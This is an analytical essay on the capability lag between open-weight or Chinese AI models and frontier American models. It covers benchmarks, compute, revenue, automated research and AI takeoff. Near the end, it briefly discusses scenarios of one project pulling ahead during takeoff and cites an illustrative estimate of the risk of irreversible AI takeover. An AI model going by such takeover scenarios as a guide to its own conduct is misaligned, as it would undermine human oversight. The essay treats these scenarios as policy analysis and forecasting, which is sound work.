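Meta had nearly caught up when it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Epoch AI gave the model 128.1 points, two fewer than the best model at the time. Nine months later, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.5. That was one point below OpenAI's o1-preview, which was almost seven months old, and seven points below the full version, o1.

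Mistral, a French company with far less money than Meta but the same freedom to buy chips, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. It scored 134.2, also just short of o1-preview. Three weeks later DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 139.6, although export controls kept DeepSeek from buying the best chips.

Meta's problem with Llama 4 was probably not a lack of hardware. Meta had more chips than almost any other company, but training its flagship, Maverick, took only about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, one-seventeenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. A Chinese competitor with about twice Maverick's training compute did much better.

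Money did help Meta try again. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark but kept the model's parameters private. On Epoch AI's newer version of the index, Muse Spark scored 155.1, about level with the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Meta had reduced its lag from seven months to two in a year. By November its best model was ahead of every Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' index, though Anthropic still led. Meta's recovery and xAI's similar climb suggest that a very rich follower can get close to the frontier quite quickly, though neither company has shown that it can stay there.

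### Can the tests be trusted?

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, or even on the benchmark's own questions, so that the model scores higher than its general ability warrants. Followers seem to do this more than leaders, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI checked this with PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 did much worse than even Opus 4.6. CAISI's other results vary a great deal:

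| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Best American model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | No | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench (cyber attacks) | Yes | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | Yes | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |

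The gap on ExploitBench, which is public, is almost as large as on PortBench, so secrecy isn't the only reason for the differences. Most of the tests with small gaps have become too easy, with every model scoring over 90 percent. The software results are also evidence against Lambert's expectation that open models would stay closest to the leaders in coding.

Across 17 benchmarks, open models in mid-2026 were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Public tests therefore understate the lag by a factor of almost two. On both kinds of test the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek first released R1, and has grown since. The private results may overstate the lag, however. Some of these tests are not completely private, and the known exceptions tend to favour closed models. Testers also try more closed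 models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to reach a given score early by luck.

Poor hosting can make open models look worse than they are. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid the Chinese developer's own service and rent the model from another company, which may run it badly. CAISI instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two tests. It still found a lag of six months. But GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, a difference larger than the gap between most of the models in those tests.

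In its capability tests, CAISI also used American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, because those safeguards would block many cyber tasks. This makes sense for measuring capability, but the public can't use the models in this form. For a customer who wants help with cyber tasks, the gap may be much smaller, and the less restricted open model may even be more useful.

All these lags are measured between release dates. Leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or business reasons, so their private lead can be longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's latest generation, they put the delay at about 114 days. Followers have some delay too, so the correction is smaller than these figures, but it might still add a month or two to the lag.

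Average scores can also hide differences in how useful models are. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. Lambert thinks the leading American companies have a better sense of which abilities matter to users, and that an average can hide a dramatically worse result on one test. If Lambert is right, the lag in useful work is probably longer than the ECI suggests.

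### Does the lag follow the compute ratio?

The ratio of leaders' training compute to that of open-model developers has probably grown. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train in 2024 and that V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 in April 2026, a threefold increase in 16 months. If frontier compute kept to its trend of growing fivefold a year, it grew about 8.5-fold over the same period, and the ratio roughly tripled. At current rates, a tripling should add about five months to the lag.

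The ECI lag seems to have grown by only a month, although the two averages cover different periods. The individual benchmarks show that the lag has grown since January 2025, and an increase of five months would be hard to rule out with measurements this rough.

The expected lag is also hard to calculate, because the leaders no longer disclose how much compute they use. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, seven times as many as V4 Pro. Its estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, is about 50 times as many as V4 Pro. If the methods were equally good, the formula would give a lag of 9 months behind GPT-5 and 18 months behind Grok 4. These estimates may also leave out a growing part of the leaders' work. Qian cites a projection that post-training will account for 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from 5 percent in early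 2024.

Followers lag by eight to ten months on the private benchmarks. If leaders use about seven times as much compute as followers, the compute gap fully explains this lag, and followers only seem surprisingly close because public tests overstate their abilities. If the ratio is closer to 50, followers must be getting about seven times as much out of each operation as leaders do.

DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ECI score three months later, with about an eighth of the estimated training compute. Better algorithms or distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) could explain this, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

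Lambert had expected the American companies' much greater resources to give them a wider lead, and suggests that diminishing returns might explain why they haven't. The lag formula already accounts for diminishing returns, because it uses the logarithm of the ratio. If returns diminished so much that extra compute stopped helping the leader, the frontier would slow down and the capability gap would shrink. Neither has happened on the ECI, where the leaders still gain about 14 points a year and the gap has stayed at 7 or 8 points. The gap did shrink on LiveBench, but scores there can't go above 100.

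The data are more informative about export controls. All else equal, a follower limited to 2020 chips should fall behind by about two more months each year. At that rate, China's lag would have grown by seven months between the first controls in October 2022 and spring 2026. But recent figures for the lag, at six to eight months, are in the lower half of the range since 2023, so Chinese developers have not been falling behind in this way. They were never as restricted as this calculation assumes, partly because they could rent chips abroad.

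That may be changing. According to Tom's Hardware, the US government has tightened its rules for Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. But Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation in October, at almost the same time. If the lag does grow to nine months, it will be hard to tell whether the chip rules or the distillation defences caused it. Western developers of open models could provide a comparison, since they face the same obstacles to distillation but can still buy the chips.

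## Does a lead feed on itself?

Followers have stayed within months of the frontier for several years, so the leaders' advantage doesn't seem to have snowballed. It still could in two ways, neither of which requires chips to get cheaper. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute for the next models. AI systems can also help develop their successors, so the company with the best ones may progress fastest.

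### When revenue widens the gap

The revenue loop doesn't automatically increase a lead. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute, and both spend all their revenue on the next generation of chips. If revenue is proportional to compute, the leader earns ten times as much, buys ten times as many chips, and still has ten times the follower's compute.

The ratio of the leader's compute to a follower's grows only if revenue rises more than proportionally with compute. If revenue is proportional to compute to the power of 1.2, a ratio of 10 becomes 16 after one round of reinvestment and 28 after two. With an exponent of 0.8, it falls to 6.3 and then 4.4. The exponent is higher when customers insist on the best model and lower when cheap rivals are good enough for most work. Cheaper chips don't affect the ratio, because they increase the compute everyone can buy by the same factor.

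OpenAI's experience is the best evidence that a lead in revenue can disappear. In the third quarter of 2025, its revenue was about two and a half times Anthropic's. A year later, Anthropic's revenue was 70 percent higher than OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
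| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from the prospectus for its stock market listing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). However, the third-quarter results are unaudited (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

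OpenAI is private, so its numbers mostly become public through investors. The $10 billion revenue figure comes from one unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the two earlier figures in the table follow from the growth rates that person gave. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts the loss at $10.9 billion, while Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, puts it at $13.5 billion. The lower figure matches OpenAI's adjusted operating margin of −109 percent, so it probably leaves out some costs that the higher one includes, such as paying staff in shares.

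The two companies have also calculated revenue differently. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. Anthropic seems to count the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as a cost. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, which is about a sixth of its revenue for the period. Subtracting a sixth from its third-quarter revenue would leave Anthropic with about $14 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI.

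Anthropic overtook OpenAI mainly by selling tools for programming and office work. OpenAI's sales then surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, but customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who put annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's own outlook. (This measure projects recent usage over a whole year, so it isn't comparable with the revenue in the table.)

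Better models bring in revenue, but the gain can disappear within a quarter. Many business customers pay by usage, so they can cut back as soon as a rival has something better.

### Who pays for the compute?

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent two dollars on compute and infrastructure for every dollar it earned. A year later it spent 55 cents. That left enough for its operations to generate cash for the first time, a total of $3.9 billion in six months (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In the third quarter, compute spending rose to about 58 cents per dollar earned.

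OpenAI's revenue falls far short of its costs. For 2026, it expected $36 billion in revenue and had committed about $50 billion to compute. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) reports that the company forecasts $840 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030 and $856 billion in spending on compute and infrastructure. Revenue would therefore fall slightly short of that spending, even before staff and other costs.

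These forecasts come from a presentation by a company seeking investors, and its cash burn is already higher than planned. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 percent more than an earlier projection, and another $40 billion in 2027.

OpenAI can afford this because investors make up the difference. It raised $122 billion in March and had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would last about three years at the rate OpenAI is expected to use it in 2027. Outside capital therefore breaks the revenue loop, at least for a while, because a company that has fallen behind in sales can keep buying as much compute as the leader.

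But investors also favor leaders. Anthropic's listing in November and the private share sales alongside it raised over $100 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), about three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. OpenAI, meanwhile, had to shrink its latest funding round and accept a lower valuation than it wanted. It was still valued at $1.25 trillion, compared with about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic at its listing price, so being second has not hurt it much with investors yet.

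Paying for compute is much harder for a small follower. Z.ai, which develops some of the best Chinese open models, raised about $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, enough to cover five days of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill. Alibaba is better placed because it can fund its Qwen models from its online shopping and cloud businesses, much as Google and Meta can use their advertising revenue. The revenue loop is a barrier for followers without a rich parent company or patient investors.

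### How followers weaken the loop

Followers can hurt a leader's revenue without earning much themselves. If a cheap open-weight model is good enough for a task, the leader can't charge much more for it. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* (2026) describes OpenAI cutting its prices partly because of cheaper Chinese open-weight models and partly to win customers from Anthropic.

Price competition has so far slowed Anthropic's growth only slightly. Lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the same quarter despite its price cuts, so lower prices may bring in enough extra usage to make up for the lost revenue.

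Some of the leader's revenue pays for its competitors' chips. Anthropic has to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, as Hindustan Times reports from the prospectus. All three build or sell models that compete with Claude. Google has also invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, so it profits from Anthropic's success as both a supplier and an investor, and can use the proceeds to catch up.

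Turning revenue into chips also takes time. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on compute it had to buy at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. Some of the Google-designed chips it has arranged to use will arrive only between 2028 and 2031. A lead in sales in 2026 may therefore pay for a lead in compute several years later, if the sales last that long.

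If they don't, the leader still has to pay. Anthropic's commitments came to $895.4 billion by the end of September, about 13 years' worth of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and many of the payments are due whether or not it uses the capacity. Amodei said early in 2026 that a company that expected tenfold annual growth and got only fivefold would go bankrupt. To benefit from the revenue loop, the leader has to bet that it will continue, and the bigger the bet, the more damage a successful follower can do.

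### When AI does the research

The second loop can work even for a company that earns nothing from its best model. A developer with an AI system that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results can use it to build a better one, which then helps build the next. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September.

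Writing code is only part of research, so automating 90 percent of it doesn't make research ten times as fast. If coding used to take a third of researchers' time and AI now does the automated part instantly, 70 percent of the original work remains, and research goes 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7). To double the pace, AI has to eliminate half of all the work, which includes deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish.

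This fits what the companies have found so far. Anthropic keeps an index of AI's role in its research and has found no sustained twofold acceleration. OpenAI claims to have an automated "research intern", but an intern normally needs someone else to choose the project. Cunningham and colleagues also concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops weren't strong enough yet. The pace could still become much faster later, because in the calculation above, each further tenth of the work that AI takes over adds more speed than the one before. Going from 30 to 40 percent raises the speed from 1.4 to 1.7 times the original, while going from 80 to 90 percent raises it from 5 to 10 times.

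How much a company gains from automated research depends on how good its models are and how much compute it has. A better model makes each automated researcher more useful, and more compute lets the company run more of them and more experiments. A follower that stole the leader's best model but had a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many copies, and those copies would have to share a tenth of the experimental compute. It would match the leader's capability at first, but it couldn't keep pace with the leader's research.

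### What a faster pace does to a four-month lead

If the pace of progress doubles, the capability gap from a four-month lead doubles too. The frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year on the ECI, so a four-month lead equals 4.7 points. At 28 points a year, the same lead would equal 9.3 points.

Whether the lag stays at four months depends on when the follower speeds up. Suppose the leader's pace doubles today and stays there. One year later, the follower could be in any of these positions:

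| When the follower's pace doubles | Capability gap after a year | Time lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader's | 4.7 points | 2 months |
| When it reaches the leader's present level, four months later | 9.3 points | 4 months |
| Not within the year | 18.7 points | 8 months |

In the first row, the leader's better methods leak immediately, or both companies can use the same AI system for research. The follower's gap then shrinks in time and stays the same in points. In the second row, the follower has to build an equally good research system itself but has enough compute to run it. The third row could describe a follower that gets an equally good model but can't afford to run enough copies.

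Automated research helps the leader most if it happens in private and requires a lot of compute. The leader could keep its best model for its own researchers, which would prevent followers from renting it or training on its answers. But a model that nobody outside the company can use brings in no revenue, and a leader short of chips has to choose between running experiments and serving customers.

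### Bostrom on leads and takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses an extreme version of this in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and asks whether one project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. His answer depends on how long the lead is compared with the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts days, a project that is a few months ahead will finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, a few months' lead hardly matters, and several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

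*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives an example scenario with 18 months between AI that fully automates programming and AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost any intellectual task. A follower seven months behind would reach the first milestone when the leader was about 40 percent of the way to the second. If the follower then went at the same speed, the leader would be the only one with the more capable AI for seven months. That is a long time if AI is by then doing years of research in a month, but it is not obviously enough to make the lead permanent. The 18 months is only an illustration, and the group is highly uncertain about it.

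The economist Robin Hanson has long disputed scenarios in which one project pulls away from everyone else. He argues that progress usually comes from many small improvements made in many places, and that these leak between competitors. Followers would then speed up along with the leader, as in the first row of the table. AI development has mostly worked this way so far, partly because employees change jobs.

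Hanson's reply is weaker if AI does most of the research. An AI system can't take ideas to a rival company the way an employee can, unless somebody steals the system. Faster progress also means that a follower falls further behind during any delay in copying. If an idea takes six months to leak and progress has become four times as fast, the leader will have made two years of progress at the old pace by the time the follower hears about it. The fact that ideas have always leaked is therefore not enough to dismiss Bostrom's argument, because they would also have to leak faster.

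### Can a leader afford to slow down?

In 2026 leading developers paused some of their training and withheld some models over safety concerns. A pause directly shortens the leader's lead by at most the length of the pause, and by that much only if the follower keeps going at full speed. A pause of a few weeks therefore has little effect on a lead of six or seven months. It would matter more in the middle of a takeoff, because developers would make more progress in the same few weeks.

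If the leader withholds a finished model, the public gap narrows because followers keep releasing theirs. The leader still has the better model and can use it for research, but it loses revenue. Caution can also affect a company's access to capital. Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, and Anthropic raised its $100 billion two months later. Investors had other reasons to be careful about OpenAI by then, so it is hard to know what the delay cost.

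Opponents of an American slowdown argue that it would give China a chance to overtake the United States. The second loop strengthens this argument, since an American pause just before research speeds up might let a Chinese developer reach that speedup first and then widen its lead. The AI Futures Project, which supports slowing down, responds that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to train on and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible for a follower that depends heavily on distillation, but less so for one that can find its own improvements, and nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from each.

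Both sides therefore think the lead is worth having, but they disagree about whether the leader should preserve it or use it up by slowing down. In the 18-month scenario, a leader seven months ahead could take up to 25 months over its takeoff and still finish no later than a follower going at full speed. If the follower slowed down as well, the leader could take longer. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which slowing down in this way reduces the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The percentages are illustrative, but they reflect the group's view that a lead of this size could reduce the risk substantially and still leave it high.

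Its proposals would make automated research less valuable by limiting both the compute available for it and how new the AI doing it can be. One would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for improving their models. This would weaken the research loop while letting the revenue loop continue. Another would let companies use AI for research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

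The best Chinese models are six to eight months behind the best American ones, so under the nine-month rule, American researchers would use AI systems no better than their Chinese competitors' newest ones, and possibly slightly worse. The Americans would still have far more chips to run these systems on. Unless China adopted a similar rule, the American lead in AI research would come almost entirely from compute.
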